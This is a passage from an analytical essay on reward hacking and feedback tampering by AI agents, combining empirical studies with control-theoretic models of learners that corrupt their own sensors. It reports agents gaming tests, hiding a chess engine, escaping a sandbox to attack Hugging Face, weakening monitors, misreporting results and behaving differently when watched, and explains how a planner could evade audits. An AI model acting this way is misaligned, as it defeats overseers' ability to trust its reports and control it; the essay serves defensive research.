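where $p_1$ is how often the first copy uses list comprehensions rather than loops and $p_2$ is how often the second does. If the rates are 90% and 20%, the gap is 70 points in the grader's favour. The second authority is there to rule out a simpler explanation, that the documents merely made list comprehensions more familiar or led the model to think that users want them.

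They applied the test to versions of OpenAI's o3 saved at different stages of reinforcement learning, before any safety training. The grader gap grew as training went on, while the gaps between other pairs of authorities, such as users and OpenAI's leadership, stayed near zero. In a separate test of honesty, a model must promise not to use a restricted tool and then finds that it needs the tool to finish the task. The late version's honesty depended much more on what it believed the grader rewarded than the early version's did.

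A fixed habit, such as always skipping difficult tests, would not respond to new documents about graders in this way. Training a model to hack can apparently produce more than a habit. Redwood Research trained a version of gpt-oss-120b to hack, and its grader gap on list comprehensions was 86 points, compared with 33 for the original model. The gap changed far less in Kimi K2.5, a second model trained to hack.

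These experiments measure whether a model follows its grader's wishes, not whether it will interfere with the grader. *Alex Meinke's Shortform* (Meinke, 2026) separates the two. It calls a model reward-seeking if the model reasons about what would earn a high reward and acts accordingly. Such a model might see that it could rig its tests but do the work properly because it expects a grader to notice. By contrast, the boat that circled the lagoon hacked its reward without any concept of reward. Meinke, a co-author of the grader study, worries that reward-seeking models will misbehave as soon as they expect the grader to be absent or easy to fool.

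peralice (2026), in *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, reports a simpler experiment of this kind on two of Anthropic's models. It added one line to a task on which both models cheated, saying that the environment was part of a benchmark measuring agent behaviour. Claude Fable 5.1 cheated in 57% of runs without the line and 53% with it. For Claude Fable 5.2 the rate fell from 34% to 7%. This suggests that the newer model's choice depended on who might be watching, although the line may also have reminded it that cheating was wrong. The comparison covers one task, and its author calls the work very tentative.

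### What agents write before they cheat

Models that reason in writing sometimes discuss a rule just before breaking it. AISI, Britain's AI Security Institute, looked for cheating in cybersecurity tests without prompting the models to cheat. The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat* reports that GPT-5.6 Sol raised concerns about prohibited actions and then carried them out, while Claude Mythos Preview recognised the rules but made exceptions for itself. Simple ignorance of the rules therefore can't explain this behaviour, but the behaviour doesn't show that the models were thinking about how their score was produced.

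Written reasoning that contains nothing suspicious is also weak evidence that an agent did not cheat. Anthropic's *Automated researchers mitigate alignment failures* reports cheating attempts in 39 of about 1,600 transcripts from AI research agents (2.4%). In an earlier case, Claude had fetched test answers from a remote server and reported only its best results. Anthropic is cautiously optimistic that it caught most of the cheating, because its model's attempts still tend to appear in the reasoning. But a monitor that relies on the reasoning will mostly find the cheating that appears there. For this reason, AISI treats the rates from its own monitor as lower bounds.

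### Current rates, and how much of the cheating is tampering

The broadest current comparison is Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, which the security company launched in December 2026. It gives the share of runs in which an agent cheated, averaged over 25 scenarios. Faisal (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals*, gives further results:

| Model | Runs with cheating |
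|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 0.8% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | 1.1% |
| Claude Fable 5.2, Claude Opus 5.5 | 4.1% each |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 8.0% |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen | 18.6% |
| Grok 4.7 | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 62.8% |

The smaller differences may be due to chance, since the confidence interval for Claude Opus 5.5 runs from 1.2% to 7.8%. The gap between the top and bottom of the table is far too large to be due to chance.

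These rates cover more than tampering. According to Faisal, Gray Swan counts an agent as cheating if it tampers with the scorer, reaches its goal in a way that defeats the purpose, or crosses a boundary. In one scenario, an agent asked to free up space deleted a large file that another team was still using, which was harmful but did not affect the feedback channel. Because the overall rate combines all three kinds of cheating, it sets only an upper limit on tampering. That limit is informative for GPT-6.2 Astra but almost useless for Gemini 3.8 Flash.

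Other measurements also mix the categories. *Reward Hacking Benchmark* (Thaman, 2026) groups tampering with evaluation functions together with skipping checks and inferring answers from stray data. NIST, the US standards agency, describes agents that solve a test by finding information they were not supposed to have, which also leaves the scorer intact.

Reward Hacking in the Wild's *Your AIs don't do what you want. This is really bad* collects 3,607 complaints about AI agents, which give a very rough idea of the proportions. A language model labelled 217 of them as reward hacking, 87 as faking a metric and 45 as tampering with tests, though a complaint could have several labels. Nobody has verified the complaints, and users are more likely to notice a deleted file than a weakened test.

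*You cannot allow an AI to break the law* (Ward, 2026) summarises a study in which Palisade Research told models to beat Stockfish, a chess program far too strong for them. OpenAI's o3 hacked the game in 88% of runs, for example by editing the file that stored the board, and never won fairly. An earlier model, o1-preview, attempted hacks in 36% of 123 runs. The board file was both the game and the record of it, so editing it changed the plant and the feedback channel at once. Whether that counts as feedback tampering depends on how the term is defined.

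*Reward-Hacking is potentially ill-defined* (Hoang, 2026) reports a similar test of OpenAI's Astra, which was supposed to rely on its own ability. Astra secretly used a chess engine in all 20 runs. When a file defined "your own ability" as the model's own thinking, it used the engine in none of five runs. Some of what looks like cheating may come from ambiguous instructions, though Astra's failure to disclose the engine is harder to excuse.

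### The Hugging Face incident, and cheating by imitation

In July 2026 OpenAI agents taking a cybersecurity test escaped their isolated environment and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Faisal reports that about 1,200 agents, which should have had no contact with one another, exchanged more than 70,000 messages on an unapproved bulletin board as they looked for ways to deceive the test's automatic scorer. In October 2026 OpenAI disclosed that some of its agents had weakened the systems that monitored them.

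Meinke considers the Hugging Face attack an example of reward-seeking. He argues that training had surely never rewarded such a break-in, so the agents must have arrived at it by pursuing a high score. The attack is the best available evidence that agents chose to tamper, because their messages were about the scorer and the method was new. But it does not show that each agent chose independently, since they could read one another's messages.

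*Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) found that agents cheated much more often after seeing a teammate's cheat accepted. It reports 17 experiments with 20,111 agents running on six frontier models, in which some agents could see their teammates' submissions. When the record of submissions was empty, 33% of agents cheated in the first round after being told that work passing the visible tests would be accepted. Of those that saw a teammate's cheat accepted, 94% cheated. Among agents given a new problem with an empty record, 70% of those that had seen an accepted cheat earlier cheated again, compared with 32% of those that had not.

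Cheating carried over to a new task even though the agents' parameters presumably did not change, so reward during the experiment had not reinforced it as a habit. But most agents also copied a cheat labelled as rejected, which an agent choosing whatever the checker would accept should have avoided. Much of the spread therefore looks like imitation. A few agents that understand a scorer may be enough to spread tampering to many that do not.

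### The limits of the evidence

*Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control* judged 19 studies by whether they measured what they set out to measure, covered it fully and applied outside the laboratory. It rated the evidence for reward hacking, which came from two studies, as "weakly plausible", a judgement of the quality of the evidence rather than the probability of the risk. None of the studies did well on whether its results would hold in real use, and the review regards tampering under natural conditions as unconfirmed. The selection of studies probably favoured striking positive results, because those attract more attention.

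The review rated situational awareness, a model's ability to understand and use facts about its own circumstances, "weakly implausible". A channel-modelling agent needs this ability. But the review covers models available up to mid-2025, and later results from Fable 5.2 and the Hugging Face incident make that rating look out of date. The incident also answers part of the objection about artificial settings, because the agents attacked a real company. But the incident had no comparison group, so nobody can say which part of the agents' training or instructions caused the attack.

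### Confining the damage

*Gradient Routing Localizes and Removes Unintended Behaviors in RL* (Ward, Hu and colleagues, 2026) shows how detecting and penalising tampering during training can fail, and offers an alternative called GRAFT. The main experiment gives an 8-billion-parameter model arithmetic puzzles. The model returns both its solution and the function that tests the solution, and gets full reward if the solution passes. It can therefore cheat by returning a test that always passes, or by deleting the rule that each number may appear only once. A monitor detects the always-passing test but not the deleted rule.

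GRAFT adds two sets of new neurons to the model and leaves the original parameters fixed. Training then works as follows:

1. The model attempts puzzles with both sets switched on, and the monitor checks each attempt without changing its reward.
2. If the monitor flags an attempt, only the "forget" set learns from it, at double strength. Otherwise both sets learn.
3. In parallel, the "retain" set trains alone on other programming problems where these hacks are impossible.
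4. After training, the developers delete the forget set.

The table shows how often the trained models cheated on puzzles that allowed it:

| Method | Rate of cheating |
|---|---|
| Ordinary training | More than half |
| Penalty for detected cheating | About 26% |
| GRAFT's added neurons, but both sets learn from everything | About 22% |
| GRAFT | Almost none |

With the penalty, the model stopped using the test that always passes and deleted the rule instead. A developer who relied on the monitor would have concluded that the model was honest. The model did not need to understand the monitor to make this switch. It was already deleting the rule in 1.6% of attempts before reinforcement learning began, and once the other method was no longer rewarded, ordinary reinforcement could make the deletions more common. The tampering detector in the apple-collecting experiment failed in much the same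 way.

GRAFT avoids this because cheating that the monitor detects still earns full reward, so cheating that the monitor misses has no particular advantage in training. Before the deletion, the model returned always-passing tests in up to 38% of attempts. Afterwards it almost never cheated in any way, and on a version of the puzzles where cheating was impossible, its solve rate was about 16 percentage points higher than the starting model's. In a separate experiment, a 32-billion-parameter model learned from recorded coding sessions that contained hacks, and it never hacked even when prompts encouraged it to.

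Hu and colleagues acknowledge that they have tested only small models and simple monitors. The method also depends on which kind of cheating the model finds first. If the monitor had missed most of the cheating from the start, both sets of neurons would have learned to cheat, and deleting one set would have left the cheating in the other. In the puzzle experiment, the monitor was a fixed program that the model could not alter. An agent that can alter its monitor could control which of its attempts are flagged.

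## Does control theory already solve reward tampering?

Like GRAFT, the theorems of adaptive control rely on parts of the system that the learner cannot alter. Several writers think control theory can help align AI systems, but none of the works below claims that an existing theorem covers reward tampering.

### What the proponents argue

The February 2025 essay that compared alignment to a flight to Mars makes the most intuitive case. Its author argues that, with continual correction, developers don't need to give an AI system exactly the right values before it starts to improve itself. A controller doesn't need an accurate model of the plant either. For example, a thermostat can hold a room's temperature without a model of how heat moves through the walls. A simple controller can therefore manage something much more complex than itself, and the author hopes that relatively simple AI systems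 could likewise manage far more capable ones.

The author acknowledges that this would require four things. Developers need sensors, such as evaluations and tools for inspecting a model's internals, that detect most forms of misalignment. They need ways to push the model in a known direction. They also have to act faster than the model changes, if necessary by pausing it between rounds of self-improvement. Finally, the model should start out aligned enough not to work against its controllers, which excludes a model already inclined to tamper.

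Perrier (2025), in *Out of Control*, wants formal control theory at the centre of alignment research, because tests of particular models give no guarantee about new situations. The paper's main example treats training as a control problem. The state $w_t$ contains the model's parameters, the controller chooses the update $u_t$, and a score $y_t$ measures some aspect of safety, such as toxicity:

$$w_{t+1} = w_t - u_t + \xi_t, \qquad y_t = h^\top w_t + v_t$$

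Here $\xi_t$ and $v_t$ are random noise with mean zero, and the known vector $h$ describes how each parameter contributes to the score. Standard theory then gives the best estimate of the parameters from the scores and the best update for that estimate. Engineers can design the estimator and the update rule separately, and the combination is still optimal.

This example rules out tampering because the sensor noise averages zero whatever the model does. If the model could make its toxicity score read 0.9 too low, the estimator would attribute the difference to the parameters, and the controller would hold the false score at the target.

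Perrier responds to the objection that optimisers exploit flawed measures by proposing game theory and minimax methods, which plan for the worst case within a set of possibilities. These methods can help, but how much depends on the set. If a sensor can hide an error of at most 0.1, a reading of zero means the true error is no more than 0.1. But if the sensor can hide an error of any size, a reading of zero puts no limit on the true error, and planning for the worst case doesn't provide one.

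Ben Recht, who writes a newsletter on feedback and control, has a more general reservation about optimal control, the branch of the field behind Perrier's example. He calls it "merely one tool in the toolbox" because it suits precisely specified systems but works poorly when the model is wrong or the state can't be measured.

### An agent that can change its own goals

Eslami and Yu (2026), in *A Control-Theoretic Foundation for Agentic Systems*, come closest to the agents at issue. Their agent can adjust its parameters, switch controllers, rearrange its software tools and revise its goals while it runs. Suppose that a Lyapunov function falls at a rate $\gamma$ when the agent does none of this. Each freedom uses up part of that rate, and their theorem guarantees stability if

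$$a\rho + b\eta + kT + \frac{\ln\nu_1}{\tau_1} + \frac{\ln\nu_2}{\tau_2} < \gamma$$

The first two terms on the left are the rates at which the parameters ($\rho$) and goals ($\eta$) change, each weighted by its effect on the Lyapunov function. The third is the penalty for the total delay $T$. The last two cover switches between controllers and rearrangements of tools. Each event can multiply the Lyapunov function by up to $\nu$, and $\tau$ is the average time between events.

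Eslami and Yu call this a stability budget. In one of their simulations, $\gamma$ was 0.609. Adaptation used 0.120 of it, delay 0.075 and switching 0.197, and the system settled. With faster adaptation, longer delays and more frequent switching, the three terms added up to 5.27, and the system diverged.

The part of the theorem about changing goals is weaker than it looks. The Lyapunov function includes the distance of the goals and parameters from fixed reference values. One condition requires the function to keep falling towards zero even while the goals and parameters are frozen, which is impossible if they are frozen at any other values. Read literally, the condition holds only when the agent has nothing left to adapt. An earlier theorem in the same paper covers only adaptation and switching and does not have this problem. The paper's simulation did not involve changing goals.

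The agent can rewrite its goals, but for tampering it matters more that it cannot change its sensor. Its measurement is $y = h(x, w)$, where $x$ is the state of the plant and $w$ stands for outside disturbances. The agent cannot modify the function $h$.

The Mars essay, Perrier, and Eslami and Yu therefore support the weak version of the claim, that control theory offers useful tools and warnings. The strong version is still worth testing because a developer could easily read it into Perrier's promise of tools for "adversarial conditions".

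### The objection about measurement

The LessWrong commenter who wrote that controllers are only as good as their feedback also argued that control theory exists because engineers usually cannot set a plant's state directly and have to work through a limited actuator. AI developers, in this view, can change any weight in a model but lack a reliable measure of how far the model is from the target. They could follow the gradient of such a measure if they had one, but feedback control will not supply it.

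The claim about gradients is too optimistic. The MIT rule followed a gradient using an accurate sensor and still became unstable, so control theory would be useful even with perfect measurements. The point about the missing measure is much harder to answer, as a small example shows.

### A learner that can move its own sensor

Suppose that a learner has to remove an error that starts at 1. Honest effort $p$ reduces the true error $e$. Influence on the sensor, $c$, reduces only the reading $m$:

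$$e = 1 - p, \qquad m = e - c$$

The learner adjusts both by gradient descent on $m^2/2$, starting from zero, but its influence on the sensor grows nine times as fast:

$$\frac{dp}{dt} = m, \qquad \frac{dc}{dt} = 9m$$

For a coding model, this could mean that weakening a test is much easier to learn than fixing the program.

Adding the two equations gives $dm/dt = -10m$, so the reading falls to zero as $\exp(-10t)$. The function $V = m^2/2$ never rises, and the learner has the bounded signals and vanishing measured error that a stability proof guarantees. But $p$ settles at 0.1 and $c$ at 0.9, so the learner has done only a tenth of the task and a true error of 0.9 remains.

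The next table shows the results of some of the classical fixes. The last column shows the results with the two parameters swapped, so that the fast one is honest effort and the slow one is influence on the sensor.

| Fix | Final reading | Final true error | True error with the roles swapped |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0.9 | 0.1 |
| Dead zone of 0.02 | 0.02 | 0.902 | 0.118 |
| Leakage of 0.1 on both parameters | 0.01 | 0.901 | 0.109 |
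| Leakage of 0.1 on the fast parameter | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Fast parameter capped at 0.1 | 0 | 0.1 | 0.9 |

Leakage on both parameters adds $-0.1p$ to the first equation and $-0.1c$ to the second. The parameters settle at $p = 10m$ and $c = 90m$, which gives $m = 1/101$ and a true error of 0.901. Leakage was meant to keep parameters from growing without bound, and neither does so here. It weakens honest effort and tampering in the same proportion.

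Leakage on $c$ alone works, but slowly. The parameter $p$ stops changing only when $m$ is zero, and $c$ can then rest only at zero, so $p$ has to reach 1. The true error barely changes at first and then halves about every 70 time units. The reading falls to about 1% of the true error within the first unit, so anyone watching the reading would think the error was gone long before it was.

Capping $c$ also works, to within the size of the cap. Once $c$ reaches a cap of 0.1, only honest effort can reduce the reading further, so $p$ rises to 0.9.

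### Why the reading cannot separate effort from tampering

Both successful fixes require the designer to know which parameter is honest effort and which corrupts the reading. The designer cannot learn this from the reading, which contains only the sum $p + c$. Swapping the two roles changes the true error but leaves the readings and the paths of both parameters exactly the same. A designer who guesses wrong and applies leakage to the fast parameter removes all the honest effort and raises the final error from 0.1 to 1.

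Moya, Thornley and Lin (2026), in *Verifier Errors in RLVR*, proved a general result of this kind for language models that learn from verifiable rewards. Their verifier accepts every correct response but also some wrong ones. The training record includes all prompts, responses and verdicts, along with the model's parameters and gradients. None of these depends on which accepted responses are correct, so a monitor with only this record cannot distinguish a run with accepted errors from a run without them.

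Likewise, no controller that relies on the record alone can guarantee to make accepted errors rarer without also making correct responses rarer. If the correct and incorrect responses were swapped, the record would be the same, so the controller would act the same way, but it would now make correct responses rarer instead of errors. Moya and colleagues point out that this limit applies to regularization, which includes the KL penalty.

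To demonstrate the problem, they trained a model with half a billion parameters to replace the digits in a sequence according to given rules. The verifier checked only the last two digits, and each prompt contained a hint in which only those two digits were correct. After 20 rounds of training, the verifier accepted 99.4% of the responses to test prompts, but only 2.2% were correct.

These worst-case results apply to a monitor whose only information about the task is the verifier's judgements. Anyone who can read code will recognise a test that always passes, and a language model acting as monitor often can too. But such a monitor uses information about right and wrong that doesn't come from the reward, which in the two-parameter example amounts to being given the identity of $c$.

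### From a learner to a planner

The gradient learner at least changes gradually. A planner that knows the formula for $m$ and is penalized less for influence than for effort sets $c = 1$ and $p = 0$ on its first step. From then on, the reading is zero and the true error stays at 1.

A monitor for parameter drift will not detect the tampering, because the parameters do not drift. The dead zone makes no difference, since the reading is already inside it. Leakage on learned parameters does not help either, because the planner chooses $c$ as an action and can choose it again at every step. If a sudden drop in the reading would look suspicious, the planner can raise $c$ gradually, as $1 - \exp(-t)$. The reading then falls as $\exp(-t)$, exactly as it would for a learner with no influence on the sensor.

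The cap still works because, if something outside the planner limits $c$ to 0.1, the planner must supply an effort of 0.9 to bring the reading to zero. Unlike leakage, which limits only how the agent learns, a cap limits what it can do. *Modification-Considering Value Learning for Reward Hacking Mitigation in RL* (2026) cites Skalse and colleagues' related theorem that designers cannot rule out reward hacking without restricting the possible policies or controlling the optimisation.

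Current language models have something of both, since gradient descent shapes them during training but they can also plan within a single task. According to *Reward hacking is becoming more sophisticated and deliberate in frontier LLMs*, earlier hacks were mostly simple or took a long time to learn, whereas recent models often reason about how they are evaluated and then hack on purpose. A model that plans like this can tamper in a new situation without any change to its weights, so monitoring the weights for drift would not reveal the tampering.

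### How much of the error the sensor can hide

The robustness theorems allow corruption that stays below a fixed limit or remains weak compared with the signals in the loop. A fixed limit as wide as the whole range of scores is useless, but a relative limit can do more. If the sensor can hide at most a fraction $\mu$ of the true error, then

$$m \geq (1-\mu)\,e, \qquad \text{so} \qquad e \leq \frac{m}{1-\mu}$$

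If the reading is 0.01, the true error is at most 0.02 when $\mu = 0.5$ but could be as large as 1 when $\mu = 0.99$.

Developers can sometimes create such a limit. Suppose half of an agent's score comes from hidden tests on a machine the agent cannot reach, and the measured error in each half cannot fall below zero. Tampering with the exposed half then hides at most half of the error. This setup is realistic for software with thorough hidden tests, though the tests still have to measure what the user wants. The limit no longer holds if there is only one grader and the agent can change it.

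Corruption can also grow as it goes round the feedback loop. *The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (2026), an overview from the research institute MIRI, describes how OpenAI built a reward model to encourage a "Nerdy" personality. The reward model also unintentionally gave higher scores to texts that mentioned goblins and similar creatures. Models learned to mention them, OpenAI fine-tuned new models on the outputs, and the habit spread. Nobody had tampered with the reward model, but the error in this one sensor returned through the training data instead of dying out. A small-gain argument would need every such route to weaken the error, including routes that the developers have not noticed.

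### Whether a better score means a better result

The early stability proofs assumed that the designer knew the sign of the plant's gain. The corresponding assumption in AI training is that a change that improves the score also improves the real result. In the example, this is true of $p$ but not of $c$. Control theorists have developed adjustment rules that find an unknown sign by trial and error, but these rules use the measured error to evaluate each trial, so they would not detect the problem.

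Moya and colleagues' analysis shows when the assumption fails. Let $A$ be the share of responses that the verifier accepts, and $q$ the share of accepted responses that are wrong. The share of correct responses is $A(1-q)$, so it falls when

$$A\,\frac{dq}{dt} > (1-q)\,\frac{dA}{dt}$$

Suppose the verifier accepts half of all responses, 30% of the accepted responses are wrong ($q = 0.3$), and acceptance is rising by one percentage point per round. Correctness then falls if $q$ rises by more than 1.4 percentage points per round.

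In simple simulated decision problems, the outcome depended on the initial value of $q$. When 10% of accepted responses were wrong at the start, correctness improved along with the reward. When 50% were wrong, correctness declined throughout. At 30%, correctness first improved and then declined. A developer who checked early in the 30% run would have seen correctness and reward rising together and relied on that relationship for too long.

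The assumption is most plausible where wrong answers almost never pass. A formal proof checker comes close to this, although someone still has to confirm that the model proved the intended statement. The assumption is least plausible for open-ended work judged by a few tests or a hurried rater.

### Who can reach the grader and the update rule

In a classical adaptive controller, the designer fixes the reference model and the adjustment rule, and nothing that happens in the loop can change them. Much AI training is similar, because the model has no ordinary access to the code that updates its weights.

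The grader is often more exposed. *Simulated Users & Sad AIs* quotes Anthropic's Sara Price describing stronger training environments as the main defence against reward hacks. The essay also mentions ways to hide tests from the model and to stop it from controlling how they run. In the example, such measures remove $c$ instead of restraining it. When possible, they are simpler and more reliable than any change to the learning rule.

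These measures are not always possible. Agents that do useful work often need wide access to computers, and the attack on Hugging Face showed that an isolated environment may not stay isolated. Developers can run a unit test on a separate machine, but a human rater has to read the model's answer, which may be persuasive without being right. Eslami and Yu deliberately drop part of the assumption by letting their agent revise its own goals. Their theorem limits how fast those goals can change, but the designer still has to enforce that limit from outside.

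### Who supplies the excitation

Persistent excitation requires signals that reveal every possible error in the parameters. In the two-parameter example, the signals that multiply $p$ and $c$ are always equal, so an increase in one and an equal decrease in the other leave the reading unchanged. The standard remedy is to vary the command, but that does not help here because if the target changes from 1 to 2, the reading rises by 1 whatever the mix of effort and tampering.

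The designer needs a measurement that $c$ does not affect. Suppose that a random 1% of measurements are audits, which report the true error. The learner still follows the gradient, and its average motion becomes

$$\frac{dp}{dt} = 0.99\,m + 0.01\,e, \qquad \frac{dc}{dt} = 9 \times 0.99\,m$$

The second equation comes to rest only when $m = 0$, and the first then requires $e = 0$. The true error therefore goes to zero, halving about every 80 time units after a short initial phase. This works whichever parameter is honest. In adaptive control terms, the audits make the signals persistently exciting, because a change in $c$ now affects some measurements and not others. The audits add only a small amount of independent information, but it is enough to remove the error without the label that leakage needed.

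Audits are less effective against a planner. Suppose that each unit of effort costs the planner 0.05, that influence is free, and that an audit imposes a penalty of $F$ times the error it finds. If a fraction $\rho$ of measurements are audits, complete tampering has an expected cost of $\rho F$ and complete honesty costs 0.05. The planner works honestly only if

$$\rho F > 0.05$$

More than 5% of measurements have to be audits when $F = 1$, and more than 0.5% when $F = 10$. But for the gradient learner, any audit rate above zero is enough in the long run.

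A planner that can recognise audits can behave well only during them, so that every audit measures an error of zero while the true error is 1 the rest of the time. Claude Fable 5.2 cheated much less often when told that its environment was a benchmark, so developers cannot assume that their audits look like ordinary work. Agents also influence what they learn from, because the designer can supply the tasks and audits, but the agents' own attempts generate most of the data.

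### Whether training favours the corruption

A sensor can make many mistakes and still provide a useful training signal. Suppose a verifier reverses 10% of its verdicts at random. Correct responses then score 0.9 on average and wrong ones 0.1, so training still favours correct responses. Now suppose a second verifier errs only by accepting one kind of wrong response. That kind scores 1, the same as a correct response, and if it is easier to produce, training may move the model towards it. As the model produces more of these responses, the second verifier's error rate may rise from well below 10% to well above it.

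Moya and colleagues express this selection in a formula. Let $s_G$, $s_H$ and $s_N$ be the directions in parameter space that most increase the log-probability of correct responses, accepted errors and rejected responses. Under exact gradient ascent on the reward, errors make up a growing share of accepted responses when

$$(s_H - s_G)\cdot(s_G - s_N) + q\,|s_H - s_G|^2 > 0$$

The first term measures whether the changes that favour correct responses over rejected ones also favour errors over correct responses. It can have either sign. The second term is never negative, and it increases with $q$ if the directions stay the same. As the model produces more accepted errors, more of its training signal comes from them, so hacking can reinforce itself.

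The theorems assume that disturbances do not depend on the learner's behaviour. This fits random labelling mistakes reasonably well, as well as errors that the model is very unlikely to encounter during training. It does not fit a repeatable flaw that the model can find, and a model that reasons about its grader may find one without first encountering it by chance. Decoupled approval can restore the assumption, but only if tampering affects all ratings in the same way.

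### The best reply from the control side

Engineers can make a theorem's assumptions hold by changing the system, for example by adding a second sensor or choosing a stronger actuator. AI developers can do much the same, and audits are the clearest example.

Moya and colleagues use audits to correct the training itself. Their method pushes the model's parameters away from accepted errors that an audit has exposed. Before applying the push, it removes any component that would change how fast the acceptance rate rises. The total share of accepted responses then grows as before, so every reduction in errors becomes a gain in correct responses. They proved that

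$$q(t) \leq \exp(-\lambda\kappa t)\,q(0) + \frac{D}{4\lambda\kappa}\bigl(1 - \exp(-\lambda\kappa t)\bigr)$$

Here $\lambda$ is the strength of the correction, $\kappa$ measures how effective it is, and $D$ is an upper limit on the pressure towards errors. This has the form of a robustness theorem, because the effect of a bad start dies out and a persistent disturbance leaves a limited error. If $D = 0.4$ and $\lambda\kappa = 1$, errors eventually make up at most 10% of accepted responses. Doubling $\lambda$ halves that limit in theory, but real training moves in finite steps and cannot apply an arbitrarily strong correction.

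The proof depends on the strong assumption that the audits cover every error the model makes. In the experiment with digits, the correction also worked with partial audits. When the researchers audited every accepted response, 97.2% of test responses were correct, and when they audited only a quarter, 95.2% were, compared with 2.2% without audits. This is good evidence that a control-style correction can work against a flawed verifier. The experiment does not test tampering, because the verifier was fixed and the small model had no way to influence the audits.

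Developers also have actuators that do not depend on the reward. Meek, Cox and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Realistic Scenarios Through Representation Engineering*, significantly reduced reward hacking by adjusting a model's internal representations while it worked. The overhead was low, and the model lost comparatively little capability. Directions they found in these representations in coding environments also reduced hacking in other domains. Adjusting the representations this way is close to applying leakage to $c$ alone. One of their methods finds the direction from labelled examples of the model's behaviour, so here too the missing information comes from outside the reward.

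*Mitigating Reward Hacking as Institutional Design* (2026), written by the same author as the Mars essay 18 months later, is the most ambitious proposal. It treats reward hacking as fundamentally a problem of missing information and describes a system modelled partly on the courts. A model may appeal if its task is impossible, so that cheating is not the only way to score. When it finishes a task, a verifier reports on its work, and the model separately confesses to anything improper. A more powerful verifier investigates disagreements between the two reports and audits a random sample of the cases where neither reported a problem.

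How much this helps depends on whether the checks fail independently. If three checks each independently miss 10% of hacks, only one hack in a thousand gets past all three. If they share a blind spot that covers 5% of hacks, at least one in twenty gets through, and training will reinforce the hacks in the blind spot.

The essay acknowledges that no such system can eliminate reward hacking. It aims to make hacking harder than doing the task properly, which is sensible when the agent is a planner that weighs effort, as in the example above. The essay also acknowledges that the system does not protect against an agent that breaks into the computers running it and forges the verifiers' messages. In the two-parameter example, such an agent would lower the reading in the audits as well. A change in $c$ would then affect every measurement exactly as a change in $p$ does, and the gradient learner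 would again settle with every check reading zero and a true error of 0.9.
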